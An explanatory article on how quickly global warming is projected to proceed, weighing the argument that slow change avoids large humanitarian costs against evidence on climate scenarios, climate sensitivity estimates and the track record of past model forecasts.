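# How gradual will global warming be, and can slow change avoid large humanitarian costs?

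## The argument from slow change and what it depends on

Global warming is the long-term rise in the average temperature at Earth's surface. People cause it mainly by burning coal, oil and gas, which adds carbon dioxide to the air and slows the escape of heat to space. The year 2025 was about 1.43 °C warmer than the 1850–1900 average, according to the World Meteorological Organization (WMO) in *Earth's climate swings increasingly out of balance* (2026). *Indicators of Global Climate Change 2025* (Forster, Walsh and colleagues, 2026) estimates that the world is warming by 0.27 °C per decade. At that rate, a child born today would be about 37 when the world had warmed by another degree.

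Some people argue that warming this slow need not cause great suffering, because 37 years is long enough to raise a sea wall, change a crop or move to another city. The argument has serious defenders, and much of it can be tested.

### The case as its proponents make it

David Henderson and John Cochrane (2017), two economists at the Hoover Institution, made this argument briefly in a Wall Street Journal article, *Climate Change Isn’t the End of the World*. They start from published estimates of damage, which are typically well under 10% of gross domestic product (GDP, the value of everything an economy produces) in 2100 and beyond. They point out that even a 10% loss after a hundred years means the economy grows 0.1 percentage points more slowly each year.

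Henderson and Cochrane also argue that whole cities could shift at a bearable cost, because owners replace most buildings about every 50 years anyway and a society could stop building on flood-prone land and build on higher ground instead. In a century Miami might sit behind dikes, as Rotterdam does now, which they call "expensive, but not prohibitively so". Much of the world's population moved from farms to cities in the 20th century, and they think moves to better climates in the 21st will be equally possible. They write that healthy societies fall apart from war, disease or chaos, not from small adjustments that everybody saw coming.

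The argument from slow change rests mainly on the sound point that buildings have to be replaced anyway. If the sea rose a metre overnight, it would ruin every building in its way, but over 150 years most of those buildings would wear out first. The extra cost of adaptation would then be only the difference between building their replacements somewhere safe and building them on the old sites.

Later versions of the argument rely less on buildings and more on wealth. In *Three tough truths about climate*, Bill Gates (2025) wrote that people will be able to "live and thrive in most places on Earth", and that poverty and disease will remain bigger threats to most poor people than climate change. In *The Economics of Climate Adaptation Optimism*, Roger Pielke summarises a preprint he wrote with Burgess and others. They argue that economic development usually improves crop yields, storm death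 rates and similar outcomes faster than climate change worsens them.

Andrew Dessler, a climate scientist at Texas A&M University, expects adaptation to go badly. Dessler (2022) thinks the rich will protect themselves and leave the poor exposed. Wealthy Texans did this after the blackout of February 2021, when they bought generators while the state did little to prevent another blackout. He also expects defences to be late and out of date when they arrive. A proposed $30 billion barrier for Houston might take 20 more years to build, and the sea could be a foot higher by then.

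The two sides disagree more about politics than about engineering. Henderson and Cochrane's argument depends on society no longer building in flood-prone areas and allowing people to move. Both sides could be right, because Henderson and Cochrane describe what adjustment would cost a society that chose well, while Dessler predicts that societies will choose badly.

Other critics disputed details of the argument. Science Feedback's *Wall Street Journal op-ed on economic consequences of climate change found naive* collected replies from five scientists. David Easterling objected that nobody rebuilds the Empire State Building every 50 years. That is true but minor, since the argument concerns most buildings, not all of them. Wolfgang Cramer made the more serious objection that the article deals only with the few sectors where adaptation is affordable, in a "North American world" without poor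 countries. The comparison with farm-to-city migration has a similar weakness. Most of those migrants moved within their own country and towards higher wages, while someone leaving a country that has become too hot may need a visa.

### Four claims inside one argument

The argument from slow change combines four claims, and evidence for one is not evidence for another.

1. The forecast claim: climate forecasts are precise enough to show that warming will be gradual.
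2. The smoothness claim: if the global average changes gradually, the things that actually harm people change gradually too.
3. The adjustment claim: people adapt as fast as the climate changes.
4. The harm claim: whatever harm remains after adaptation is small.

Climate science can settle the forecast claim mostly on its own, but the other three need evidence about weather in particular places, and about farms, houses, budgets and borders. In *Climate Change & Longtermism*, Halstead similarly divides climate risk into future emissions, the warming they cause and the impact of that warming, and he finds uncertainty in all three.

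### What goes into a forecast

Weather is what the atmosphere does at a given place and time. Climate is the average and variability of weather over a long period. *Annex VII* (2021), the glossary of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that assesses climate research, gives the classical averaging period as 30 years. The atmosphere is chaotic, meaning that a tiny difference in its state today grows into a large difference later, so nobody can forecast whether it will rain in Delhi on a given day in 2060. The climate of the 2060s may still be predictable, because it depends on how much heat enters and leaves the system.

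A climate model is a computer simulation that divides the atmosphere, ocean, land and ice into cells and calculates, step by step, how heat, air and water move from cell to cell. Models can only approximate processes too small for the cells, such as individual clouds, and modelling groups do this in different ways.

Before running a model into the future, researchers have to assume a path of emissions, called a scenario. A scenario is not a forecast, and a model can respond correctly to one that never happens. The emissions produce a forcing, a change in Earth's energy budget measured in watts per square metre. Greenhouse gases produce a positive forcing, sulphate particles from a large volcanic eruption produce a negative one, and changes in the sun can produce either.

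The energy imbalance is the heat Earth takes in minus the heat it gives off. It differs from forcing because a warmer surface gives off more heat:

energy imbalance = forcing − extra heat lost because the surface has warmed

When the imbalance is positive, heat accumulates. According to the WMO, more than 91% of this excess heat goes into the ocean and only about 1% into the atmosphere, which is a large part of why the surface warms gradually. But the ocean also makes warming slow to stop. If the composition of the atmosphere stopped changing tomorrow, the surface would keep warming until the imbalance closed. Forster and colleagues find that the imbalance has more than doubled since 1976–1995.

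Global temperature also rises and falls naturally around the trend without any change in forcing, which is called internal variability. The best-known example is El Niño, a periodic warming of the tropical Pacific that raises the global average for a year or so; its cool counterpart is La Niña. 2024 began with a strong El Niño and reached about 1.55 °C. The following year, with La Niña conditions, was 0.12 °C cooler, although greenhouse gases continued to accumulate.

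Researchers separate the trend from these swings by running an ensemble, a set of simulations whose spread they use to measure uncertainty. If they run one model many times from slightly different starting states, the spread shows only internal variability. If they use many models, the spread also shows how much modelling groups disagree about the physics.

### Precise, accurate, or neither

A forecast is precise if its range is narrow and accurate if it turns out right. If an ensemble of models predicts warming of 0.20 to 0.24 °C per decade and the world then warms by 0.30 °C per decade, the forecast was precise but wrong. A range of 0.1 to 0.5 °C per decade would have included the actual rate, but it would have been too wide to help much in designing a storm drain. Models that share a mistake can agree closely with each other, so only comparison with observations, not a narrow spread, can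 prove a forecast accurate.

The same confusion occurs in economics. In a follow-up to their article, Henderson and Cochrane cited a survey by William Nordhaus and Andrew Moffat, who combined 36 estimates from 27 studies. The survey estimated a loss of 2.04% of income for 3 °C of warming and 8.06% for 6 °C, with a margin of 2.43 points on the second figure. Henderson added the margin to the estimate, got 10.49%, and treated the article's 10% as close to the worst case. But the margin reflects the scatter among existing estimates, so it would be no wider if every study had left out the same kind of damage. Nordhaus and Moffat knew of several omissions and added 25% to cover them, a figure they chose by judgement.

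A wide range of forecasts makes both slower and faster warming more plausible. By itself, it doesn't support either of the conclusions some people draw from it, that there is no reason to worry or that catastrophe may be close. Henderson and Cochrane say that uncertainty "goes both ways", which is fair for temperature.

For harm, the two directions need not cancel. In Nordhaus and Moffat's figures, doubling the warming roughly quadruples the loss, so the loss grows with the square of the temperature. If *k* is a constant, μ the average forecast and σ its standard deviation (the usual measure of spread), then

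expected loss = *k*(μ² + σ²)

A forecast of exactly 3 °C implies a loss of about 2.0%. If the forecast is instead an even chance of 2 °C or 4 °C, the average warming is the same, but the possible losses are about 0.9% and 3.6%, which average 2.3%. The imprecision therefore raises the expected loss by a ninth. This increase is small, though a steeper curve would give a larger one. Its size depends on how harm responds to temperature, which a temperature forecast does not include.

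Imprecise predictions also make it harder to prepare. Henderson and Cochrane describe the adjustments as "widely predicted", and their argument depends on this because people can only prepare for what they foresee. An engineer who does not know how fast the sea will rise must either pay for a wall that may be too high or risk one that is too low.

### What a good forecast leaves open

Even if the forecast claim is true and the global average rises by a steady quarter of a degree per decade, the smoothness claim does not follow. The fall of 0.12 °C between 2024 and 2025 was more than four times the size of the yearly trend. People also experience local conditions, such as a failed rainy season or a week of extreme heat, rather than the global average. During the last very strong El Niño, a little over ten years ago, tens of millions of people in eastern and southern Africa could no longer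 count on having enough to eat, according to Phenomenal World (2026).

Slow warming can also have fast effects when it crosses a threshold. If summer temperatures in a district follow a bell curve, and the main crop fails whenever a summer is more than two standard deviations hotter than the old average, the crop fails about once in 44 years. If the average slowly rises by one standard deviation and nothing else changes, it fails about once in six. *Climate Change Is Death by a Thousand Cuts* quotes an everyday example from Dessler, in which a group of active Texans aged about 70 gave up their neighbourhood walks because of the heat and joined a gym, which they could afford, to use the treadmills.

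Parts of the climate system may also have thresholds, called tipping points, past which they change largely on their own. The word "abrupt" can mislead here, because the IPCC uses it for large-scale climate change that takes place over "a few decades or less", which an economist who thinks in 50-year building cycles might call gradual.

The claim that people can adjust needs separate support even where local change is smooth. At the current rate, the climate will warm by about another 1.35 °C over the 50-year life of a house built today, so its builder has to design for a climate that nobody in the area has lived in. Adaptation also takes money and, for those who want to leave, permission to move. Even Gates, who is optimistic, concedes that most people in countries near the equator will not be able to relocate. People who would be safer elsewhere but lack the means or permission to move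 are known as trapped populations.

Global warming can do large harm even after people have adapted to it. Economists separate the adjustment cost, which is the extra loss people suffer while their way of life still fits the old climate, from the equilibrium cost, which is the loss that remains once they have fully adapted. A farmer who has switched to the best crop for a drier climate may still grow less than before.

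The harm claim could still hold even if the others fail. If incomes grow fast enough, people might suffer less from the weather in 2100 than they do now, even with poor forecasts and slow adaptation. Pielke and his co-authors expect roughly this. Halstead concedes much of it, reporting models in which 4 °C of warming does damage worth around 5% of global GDP while income per person rises by several hundred percent over the century. But these averages can mislead. Halstead adds that many low- and middle-income countries have never had sustained growth, and that a significant fraction may end up worse off than today.

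### Counting the cost in people

Whether the remaining harm is "small" depends on how it is measured, and money understates harm to poor people. Gates writes that the 30 countries with the lowest scores on the United Nations' Human Development Index hold one in eight of the world's people but produce only about a third of 1% of global GDP. If those countries lost half their output, roughly a billion people would face disaster and global GDP would fall by about 0.17%. Gates's figure for their share of GDP looks low, but even if it were tripled, the fall would be only 0.5%, a quarter of what Nordhaus and Moffat estimate for 3 °C. Similarly, the typical small farmer in a poor country makes about $2 a day, by Gates's account. A drought that destroyed a whole year of that income would cost about $730, roughly the price of a minor roof repair in a rich country. Money can also overstate human harm,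 because a hurricane that wrecks expensive property in a well-evacuated area may do billions of dollars of damage and kill very few people.

Some economic models include heat deaths and undernourishment but convert them into a share of GDP, so a reader can't tell how much of the resulting figure reflects human harm and how much reflects lost property or production.

Humanitarian cost here therefore means three counts of people: excess deaths, people displaced and for how long, and people in severe hunger.

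Excess deaths are deaths above the number expected had the event not occurred. Counting them includes heatwave victims whose death certificates mention only heart failure. It also addresses the climate scientist Patrick Brown's fair point that humanity was never close to sufficiently adapted to any climate. Weather killed people before the warming began, so only the additional deaths should be attributed to warming, and any reduction in deaths from cold should be subtracted. The main weakness of this method is that the expected number of deaths is always an estimate.

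Displacement is forced movement from home, including evacuation. A count of displaced people means little without a duration, since a million people away for a week is about 19,000 person-years, while 100,000 people away for two years is 200,000. Severe hunger covers people who regularly go without food, or who can eat only by selling the seed, tools or animals they depend on for a living. Families who sell their seed often stay hungry after a drought ends because they have nothing left to plant.

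The counts of deaths, hunger and displacement should stay separate, because one person can flee, go hungry and die in the same disaster, and a sum would count that person three times. A low displacement count may mean that people were safe at home or that they could not afford to leave, and only the figures for deaths and hunger can show which.

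## Getting a rate of warming and its error range from climate models

To forecast a warming rate, researchers choose a scenario, run a set of climate models under it, discard or give less weight to models that fit the observed climate badly, and divide the resulting warming by the number of decades. The choice of scenario can change the projected warming by 2100 by more than a degree, and the choice of which models to discard or how to weight them can change it by several tenths of a degree.

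### Choosing the emissions

Modelling groups coordinate through the Coupled Model Intercomparison Project (CMIP), which gives every group the same scenarios to run. The IPCC's 2021 report used results from the sixth round, CMIP6. The IPCC's *Future Global Climate* explains that in the names of CMIP6 scenarios, such as SSP2-4.5, the first number identifies a storyline about society and the last is the approximate forcing in 2100, in watts per square metre.

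The highest of these scenarios, SSP5-8.5, has no equivalent in the next round, CMIP7. Van Vuuren, O'Neill and colleagues (2026), who designed the new set, write in *The Scenario Model Intercomparison Project for CMIP7 (ScenarioMIP-CMIP7)* that emissions that high "have become implausible". They cite the falling cost of renewable energy, the spread of climate policy and recent trends in emissions. The new High scenario assumes that governments roll back their existing climate policies, yet its emissions reach only 55 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide a year in 2100, compared with about 126 billion in SSP5-8.5.

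*The CMIP7 emissions scenarios* (Hausfather 2026) ran the old and new scenarios through the same emulator, a simple climate model that reproduces the global temperature of much larger ones. Warming in 2100 was about 4.7 °C under the old SSP5-8.5 scenario and 3.3 °C under the new High scenario. The top of the 5–95% range fell further, from 6.2 °C to 4.4 °C.

Hausfather finds that SSP5-8.5 leads to roughly 1.7 °C more warming than today's policies imply, and attributes about 0.7 °C of that difference to real progress on emissions. The rest exists because SSP5-8.5 was always an unlikely worst case. People who treated it as a forecast were expecting too much warming, but dropping it does not lower the warming to expect from current policies.

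Very large warming also remains possible. In the Medium scenario, where policy stays as it was in 2025, warming reaches 2.9 °C in 2100, with about a 3% chance of passing 4 °C by then and a 25% chance by 2150. In the High scenario, the chance of passing 4 °C by 2150 is around 60%. These odds apply only if the world follows the given scenario. Van Vuuren and colleagues do not assign probabilities to the scenarios, describe plausibility as a subjective judgement, and accept that emissions could fall outside the scenarios' range. They also assume that climate change does not damage the economies producing the emissions, which is hardest to believe in the High scenario.

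### Three sources of uncertainty

Projections of future temperature differ because nobody knows future emissions, because models respond differently to the same emissions, and because of internal variability. Lehner, Deser and colleagues (2020), in *Partitioning climate projection uncertainty with multiple large ensembles and CMIP5/6*, measured each as a variance (the square of the standard deviation) and added them:

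total variance = emissions + model response + internal variability

For internal variability, they took the variance among repeated runs of each model and averaged it over all the models. For model response, they averaged each model's runs, which cancels most of the natural swings, and took the variance among those averages. For emissions, they averaged all the models under each scenario and took the variance among those scenario averages.

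Which source matters most depends on how far ahead the forecast looks:

| Years ahead | Largest source of uncertainty in global temperature | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | Internal variability | The scenarios have barely separated, and a strong El Niño can outweigh several years of trend |
| 30 | Model response | Differences between models have had time to accumulate |
| 75 | Emissions | The scenarios have moved far apart |

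Lehner and colleagues find that emissions become the largest source of uncertainty in projected warming at about mid-century. Similarly, in *Emergent constraints on climate sensitivity and recent record-breaking warm years* (Boardman, Clarke and colleagues, 2026), the central estimates for 2030 lie between 1.4 and 1.5 °C in all four scenarios, but those for 2090 range from 1.7 to 4.2 °C. What governments do about emissions now will have almost no effect on the temperature in 2030, so anyone planning for the next decade can largely ignore the choice of scenario.

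Whether emissions are the main source of uncertainty 75 years ahead depends partly on which scenarios are compared, and the new CMIP7 set covers a narrower range. In Hausfather's results, the central estimates for warming by 2100 run from 1.6 °C in the lowest CMIP7 scenario to 3.3 °C in the highest, a spread of 1.7 °C. The 5–95% range within the Medium scenario alone is just as wide, from 2.2 to 3.9 °C. Uncertainty about the climate's response therefore now matters about as much for 2100 as uncertainty about emissions.

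Better models would reduce only the part of the variance that comes from model response. The width of a range is proportional to the square root of the variance, so if model response accounts for 40% of the variance, perfect models would narrow the range by only about 23%.

The relative sizes of the sources of uncertainty are different again for extreme weather. Blanusa, López-Zurita and Rasp (2022), in *The role of internal variability in global climate projections of extreme events*, counted days so hot or wet that a place used to have one about every ten years. For extreme heat, internal variability is the largest source of uncertainty for the next two decades, and by late century model response and emissions contribute about 40% each. For extreme rain, internal variability remains the largest source all century, except in parts of the tropics such as West Africa. Better climate models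 will therefore hardly reduce the uncertainty for an engineer sizing a city's drains, even if they forecast the global average perfectly.

### The transient climate response

Researchers usually summarise a model's sensitivity with its transient climate response (TCR). They raise carbon dioxide in the model by 1% a year until it has doubled, which takes about 70 years, and record how much the global average temperature has risen by then. A TCR of 1.8 °C means the model warmed by an average of 0.26 °C per decade during this experiment. The eventual warming from doubled carbon dioxide is larger, because the deep ocean is still absorbing heat after 70 years.

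TCR gives a quick estimate of warming from any forcing:

warming ≈ TCR × (forcing ÷ forcing from doubled carbon dioxide)

If the forcing in some future year is 1.5 times the forcing from doubled carbon dioxide, a TCR of 1.8 °C would mean about 2.7 °C of warming by then. A TCR of 1.2 °C would mean 1.8 °C, and a TCR of 2.4 °C would mean 3.6 °C. The approximation works best while forcing keeps rising. Once forcing levels off, it underestimates the warming because the surface is still heating up.

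The IPCC is at least 90% confident that the true TCR lies between 1.2 and 2.4 °C, which it calls the very likely range, and its best estimate is 1.8 °C. Six of the 31 CMIP6 models that Boardman and colleagues list have a TCR above 2.4 °C, and none has a TCR below 1.2 °C. Researchers call the models with the highest TCR "hot" models, and a plain average of the ensemble gives them the same weight as the others.

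One remedy is to leave them out. Blanusa and colleagues began with five models and dropped the Canadian model CanESM5, in which clouds amplify warming more than most researchers think realistic. A gentler remedy is to give each model a weight according to how well it reproduces recent warming. Lehner and colleagues used

weight = 1 ÷ (observed trend + gap between the model's trend and the observed trend)

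so a model that warmed twice as fast as the real world still counts half as much as a perfect match. For its 2021 report, the IPCC adjusted the CMIP6 projections to fit observations and averaged them with projections from an emulator. In SSP5-8.5 this lowered the central estimate for late-century warming from 4.8 to 4.4 °C and the top of the range from 6.5 to 5.7 °C. In SSP2-4.5, which is close to current policies, the central estimate fell by only 0.2 °C.

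### How an emergent constraint works

Screening requires a way to tell which models are too hot. The usual method is an emergent constraint, which uses differences between models to turn a measurement of the present climate into an estimate of something nobody can measure yet. Boardman and colleagues applied this method to TCR.

1. They chose a quantity that they could obtain from both the models and the real world, namely the warming between the averages for 1975–1985 and 2014–2024. Averaging over 11 years removes most of the effect of El Niño.
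2. They recorded this past warming and the TCR for each of 31 models, using one run per model. The British model UKESM1-0-LL warmed by 1.44 °C and has a TCR of 2.79 °C, while the Japanese model MIROC6 warmed by 0.54 °C and has a TCR of 1.55 °C.
3. They fitted a straight line through the 31 points. From the values they list, the line is roughly TCR = 0.6 + 1.5 × past warming.
4. They averaged four records of observed temperature and read off the TCR that matched. Observed warming of a little over 0.8 °C corresponds to a TCR of 1.81 °C.
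5. They combined the scatter of the models around the line with the uncertainty in the observations, which gave a 90% range of 1.28 to 2.33 °C.

The line is called "emergent" because it appears only when researchers compare many models. They have a physical reason to expect it, because greenhouse gases have caused most of the forcing in recent decades and will cause most of it in future. A model that responds strongly to these gases should therefore have warmed more already.

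The starting date matters because of aerosols, fine particles in air pollution, many of which cool the surface by reflecting sunlight. A sensitive model with strong aerosol cooling can produce the same past warming as an insensitive model with weak aerosol cooling. Lehner and colleagues note that the global effect of aerosols has been roughly constant since the 1970s, so the warming since then is a better test of a model's response to greenhouse gases.

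Most of the error range comes from the scatter between models. EC-Earth3-Veg has a TCR of 2.62 °C and MRI-ESM2-0 has one of 1.64 °C, but both warmed by 0.96 °C over the period, so even a perfect thermometer record couldn't be used to choose between them.

### Is the IPCC's range too low?

Boardman and colleagues found that the record heat of 2023 and 2024 hardly changes the estimate. With data up to 2019, the same method gives 1.76 °C, so five more years added only 0.05 °C. When they compared their result with earlier studies, revisions to the historical temperature records had a larger effect than those five years. They conclude that the recent record years do not justify raising the likely range, and that staying below 2 °C is still possible.

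These projections may nevertheless run slightly low. Their central estimate for 2030 is 1.4 °C in three of the four scenarios, but human-caused warming had already reached 1.37 °C in 2025, according to the University of Leeds' *Major climate report shows Earth is getting hotter faster*. The difference is well within their error range.

Gyuleva, Fischer and colleagues (2026), in *Recent Temperature and Energy Imbalance Trends Point to Higher Estimates*, estimate a higher range of 1.9 to 2.6 °C. They also start from observed warming, but first try to subtract the effect of internal variability. They trained a statistical model on climate simulations to estimate, from a map of one year's temperatures, how much natural swings had warmed or cooled the globe that year. They found that natural cooling had lowered estimates based on 1981–2014, a period used by earlier researchers, by about 0.2 °C.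 For 1981–2024, the correction is only 0.1 °C and brings the best estimate to 1.8 °C, almost exactly what Boardman and colleagues found.

The higher range comes from satellites, which since 2001 have separately measured the sunlight that Earth absorbs and the heat that it gives off to space. Models mostly give similar trends for the difference between the two, the energy imbalance, partly because their developers adjust them to match it. But the trends in the two components differ widely between models. In a fast-warming model, melting ice and changing clouds make the planet absorb much more sunlight, and the hotter surface also gives off much more heat. Gyuleva and colleagues reduced the two trends to one number per model, fitted TCR against that number, and used the satellite measurements to estimate TCR for the real Earth. Their best estimate was 2.4 °C, with a range of 1.8 to 3.0 °C.

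They then took the overlap between the satellite result and the temperature results. Its upper limit, 2.6 °C, depends on using temperatures from 2001–2024. The longer record from 1981, which they call the statistically conservative choice, would have given 2.3 °C. They preferred the shorter period because the climate may have begun to respond more strongly in recent decades, although they cannot rule out that internal variability caused the difference. Relying on the shorter period is a weakness because natural variation affects short trends more, and this one ends with the El Niño heat of 2023–2024.

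The new range also need not contain the true value 90% of the time, because it is the overlap of two 90% ranges. In the press article *The world is on track to warm 25% more* (Aris 2026), another researcher, Drew Shindell of Duke University, called removing natural variability a valuable step but was not yet convinced that the satellite trends are a good test of models. Gyuleva said that the results need confirmation from other sources.

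The two teams therefore agree about the long temperature record but differ over whether to trust the satellite test and the past two decades enough to raise the estimate. Their ranges overlap between 1.9 and 2.3 °C, which is entirely within the IPCC's range.

### When every model makes the same mistake

An emergent constraint works only if the real Earth follows the same relationship as the models. If all the models share a fault, Earth may not follow that relationship, and adding more models would not help.

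The Pacific is the main suspected source of error. As the world warms, most models produce a sea-surface temperature pattern like El Niño, with strong warming in the eastern equatorial Pacific. In recent decades the observed pattern looked more like La Niña, and that part of the ocean cooled, which held down global warming. If the pattern was temporary and the models do not reproduce it, the observed warming makes the climate look less sensitive than it is. On Boardman and colleagues' line, every 0.1 °C of warming that the Pacific offset would lower the estimate of TCR by about 0.15 °C.

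Some direct evidence suggests that the models share a fault. Gyuleva and colleagues found that no model matched both temperature trends starting in 1981 and satellite trends starting in 2001 within the uncertainty. When they used 2001–2024 for both, only one family of models matched. Douville and Allan (2026), in *Constraints on Climate Change Stabilization Based on Observations of Earth's Energy Imbalance*, found that most CMIP6 models underestimate the growth in the energy imbalance, yet tend to overestimate surface warming. They also warn that constraints based on straight-line fits can give error ranges that are too narrow.

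This problem could affect both new estimates of TCR. If hardly any model matches the real Earth in both temperature and radiation, a line fitted through the models is a weak basis for a narrow range. The suspected error in the Pacific would make temperature-based estimates too low, and the satellite data also point to a higher value. These two findings make the upper half of the IPCC's range somewhat more believable than the lower half, but they do not show that its upper limit is wrong.

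### From degrees to degrees per decade

The average rate is the warming projected between 2025 and 2100 divided by 7.5 decades. The next table shows this rate for five of the seven CMIP7 scenarios, using Hausfather's projections and a starting point of 1.37 °C of human-caused warming in 2025. The starting point is slightly below the 1.43 °C the WMO measured for that year because it excludes natural swings.

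| Scenario | Warming in 2100, °C (5–95% range) | Average rate from 2025, °C per decade (range) |
|---|---|---|
| Very low | 1.6 (1.1–2.5) | 0.03 (−0.04 to 0.15) |
| Low | 1.8 (1.3–2.7) | 0.06 (−0.01 to 0.18) |
| Medium-low | 2.3 (1.7–3.3) | 0.12 (0.04 to 0.26) |
| Medium | 2.9 (2.2–3.9) | 0.20 (0.11 to 0.34) |
| High | 3.3 (2.6–4.4) | 0.26 (0.16 to 0.40) |

By this measure, the global average temperature changes gradually in every scenario. At the top of the High range, the world would warm by 1 °C every 25 years, or 0.4 °C per decade. The same calculation for SSP5-8.5 gives a central rate of about 0.44 °C per decade and an upper limit of about 0.64 °C, so removing that scenario lowered the highest rate under study by more than a third.

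A 75-year average can obscure changes in the rate of warming. The Medium scenario passes 2 °C around 2050, which means warming of about 0.25 °C per decade until then, within the lifetimes of people alive today, and 0.18 °C per decade afterwards.

Each range in the table has a 90% chance of containing the true rate of warming only if emissions follow the scenario and the emulator's climate sensitivity is accurate. The emulator takes that sensitivity from the IPCC's assessment, so if Gyuleva and colleagues are right, every rate in the table is too low.

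The spread of a CMIP ensemble is even less like a probability. Lehner and colleagues call it an "ensemble of opportunity" because it contains whatever models the world's research groups built and is not a random sample of possible climates. Some of the models are also closely related. Three of the 31 in Boardman and colleagues' list come from a single French centre, so agreement among them is weaker evidence than agreement among three independent models.

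The scenario runs also leave out some sources of uncertainty. In earlier rounds, modellers fixed the amount of carbon dioxide in the air in advance, which removed any uncertainty about how much forests and oceans would absorb. Van Vuuren and colleagues ask CMIP7 groups to start from emissions instead where their models allow it, which they expect may widen the range. The IPCC assessments normally assume no major volcanic eruption this century. Warming is therefore probably more likely to fall outside the published range than the range implies.

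### Checking a headline figure

Aris reported that, on Gyuleva and colleagues' numbers, the world is heading for 3.25 °C of warming in 2100. The comparison was with the 2.6 °C that Climate Action Tracker, a project that evaluates national climate policies, projects. Starting from 1.37 °C in 2025, the two forecasts convert to

(2.6 − 1.37) ÷ 7.5 = 0.16 °C per decade

(3.25 − 1.37) ÷ 7.5 = 0.25 °C per decade

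The higher figure comes from a simple multiplication. The midpoint of the new TCR range is 2.25 °C, which is 25% more than the IPCC's 1.8 °C, and 2.6 × 1.25 = 3.25. But this also adds 25% to the 1.37 °C that has already happened, and a new estimate of TCR cannot change warming that people have already measured. If only the warming still to come is 25% larger, the result is

1.37 + 1.25 × (2.6 − 1.37) = 2.9 °C

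or 0.21 °C per decade. The true consequence of a higher TCR could lie between 2.9 and 3.25 °C. If air pollution or the Pacific has been hiding some warming, part of it will appear later as the air gets cleaner or the ocean pattern reverses. Still, 2.9 °C is the better first estimate, and it cuts the apparent increase by more than half.

All of these rates are lower than the 0.27 °C per decade that Forster and colleagues estimate for the present. If warming continued at that pace, it would reach about 3.4 °C in 2100, slightly above the central estimate for the High scenario. A forecast of 2.6 °C therefore implies an average rate about 40% lower than today's for the rest of the century.

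## Checking the forecasts against observed warming

Climate models have a good record of predicting how much the world warms over several decades, but have been less reliable at predicting when warming speeds up or slows down. This matters now because estimates of the current rate range from 0.27 °C to about 0.45 °C per decade.

### How to score a forecast

A projection can be wrong because researchers assumed the wrong emissions, or because their model warmed too much or too little for a given amount of emissions. Suppose modellers in 1990 projected warming of 0.30 °C per decade and the world warmed by only 0.20 °C. If they had assumed that forcing would grow by 0.6 watts per square metre per decade, and it grew by only 0.4, their model had the right ratio of warming to forcing, and they only overestimated emissions.

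To separate these errors, Hausfather, Drake and colleagues, in *Evaluating the Performance of Past Climate Model Projections* (2020), divided warming by forcing and expressed the result as an implied TCR:

implied TCR = 3.7 × (warming ÷ change in forcing)

Doubling carbon dioxide produces a forcing of 3.7 watts per square metre. In the example, the model and the real world both have an implied TCR of about 1.85 °C, so the model passes.

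A fair test also uses only the years after a forecast was published. Modellers already know how much the world has warmed when they adjust uncertain parts of a model, such as its clouds, so a good match with past temperatures (a "hindcast") is weak evidence. Lewis (2023), who thinks climate models are too sensitive, makes this objection to a chart in which the CMIP5 models, the generation before CMIP6, closely match the warming from 1970 to 2020. The objection is correct, because most of that warming had happened before the modellers finished their work. Hausfather and colleagues gave the same reason for testing only forecasts.

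### Projections since 1970

Hausfather and colleagues searched for papers published before the early 1990s that projected both future temperature and future carbon dioxide, and added the main projections from the IPCC's first three reports. This gave them 17 projections published between 1970 and 2001. They compared each one with five temperature records, from its year of publication to 2017 or the end of the projection, whichever came first. They called a projection consistent with observations if the 95% range for the difference between the two included zero.

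Ten of the 17 forecasts were consistent with observed warming. Four of the others projected too much warming and three too little. When Hausfather and colleagues compared implied transient climate response (TCR) instead, 14 of the 17 were consistent with observations.

They also gave each projection a skill score, where 1 is a perfect forecast and a score below 0 means the projection did worse than a forecast of no warming. The next table shows the scores for five of the projections.

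| Projection | Skill on warming over time | Skill on warming per unit of forcing |
|---|---|---|
| Mitchell, 1970 | 0.91 | 0.41 |
| Rasool and Schneider, 1971 | 0.19 | 0.42 |
| Hansen and others, 1988, Scenario B | 0.48 | 0.79 |
| IPCC, 1990 | 0.63 | 0.86 |
| Manabe and Stouffer, 1993 | 0.71 | 0.87 |

The average score was 0.69 by both measures, so correcting for forcing raised the number of passes but not the average skill. Part of the reason is that two errors in some of the earliest forecasts happened to roughly cancel. Mitchell and several others in the 1970s assumed that the surface would respond to forcing at once, which ignores the delay caused by the ocean and gives too much warming. They also left out every greenhouse gas except carbon dioxide, which gives too little forcing. Another part may be that nobody knows past forcing exactly, which makes it harder to rule a projection out.

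Even so, these early forecasts were a hard test of the models. In the early 1970s scientists thought the world had been cooling for decades, so the modellers had no warming trend to copy.

James Hansen, a NASA climate scientist, presented the best-known projection to the US Congress in 1988. Its middle path, Scenario B, overestimated the warming up to 2017 by about 54%. Hansen's group had assumed that forcing would grow 27% faster than it did, mainly because they expected more methane and halocarbons (the family of gases that includes old refrigerants). After correcting for the forcing error (1.54 ÷ 1.27), the model was still about 21% too sensitive. About a third of that excess may come from the comparison itself, because the models report air temperature everywhere while the observed records use water temperature over the ocean, which warms a little more slowly.

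Scenario B looks better with more recent data. RealClimate's *Model-Observation Comparisons*, which climate scientists update every year, puts the observed trend since 1984 at 0.23 °C per decade. Scenario B's trend is 0.29 °C per decade, an overestimate of 26%. This percentage is not strictly comparable with the one from the earlier comparison because the start dates differ, but the fast warming since 2017 has clearly brought observations closer to the forecast.

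### The Pinatubo forecast

The June 1991 eruption of Mount Pinatubo in the Philippines gave modellers a rare chance to test a forecast within a few years. In September, Hansen's group saw early measurements of the eruption's particles in the stratosphere and estimated that the forcing would be about 1.7 times that of the 1982 eruption of El Chichón in Mexico. They put this forcing into the model they had used for the 1988 projections.

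*Potential climate impact of Mount Pinatubo eruption* (Hansen, Lacis and colleagues, 1992) forecast that strong cooling would begin late in 1991 and peak late in 1992, outweighing a developing El Niño, and that record warmth would return in the later 1990s. The forecast put the cooling at about half a degree, according to *Pinatubo global cooling on target*, a news item in Science. The Christian Science Monitor described the forecast in *'Acid Test' of Volcano-Climate Tie* in June 1992, well before anyone could check it.

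Parker, Wilson and colleagues found in *The impact of Mount Pinatubo on world-wide temperatures* that the surface cooled by up to 0.5 °C for some months in mid-1992, roughly as forecast. Discover (1994) put the coolest point late in 1992 and reported that summers in the middle of the continents were unusually cool, which Hansen had also predicted. However, Parker and colleagues found that the model did not fully reproduce the warming that changes in the winds brought to the northern continents in the winters of 1991–92 and 1992–93.

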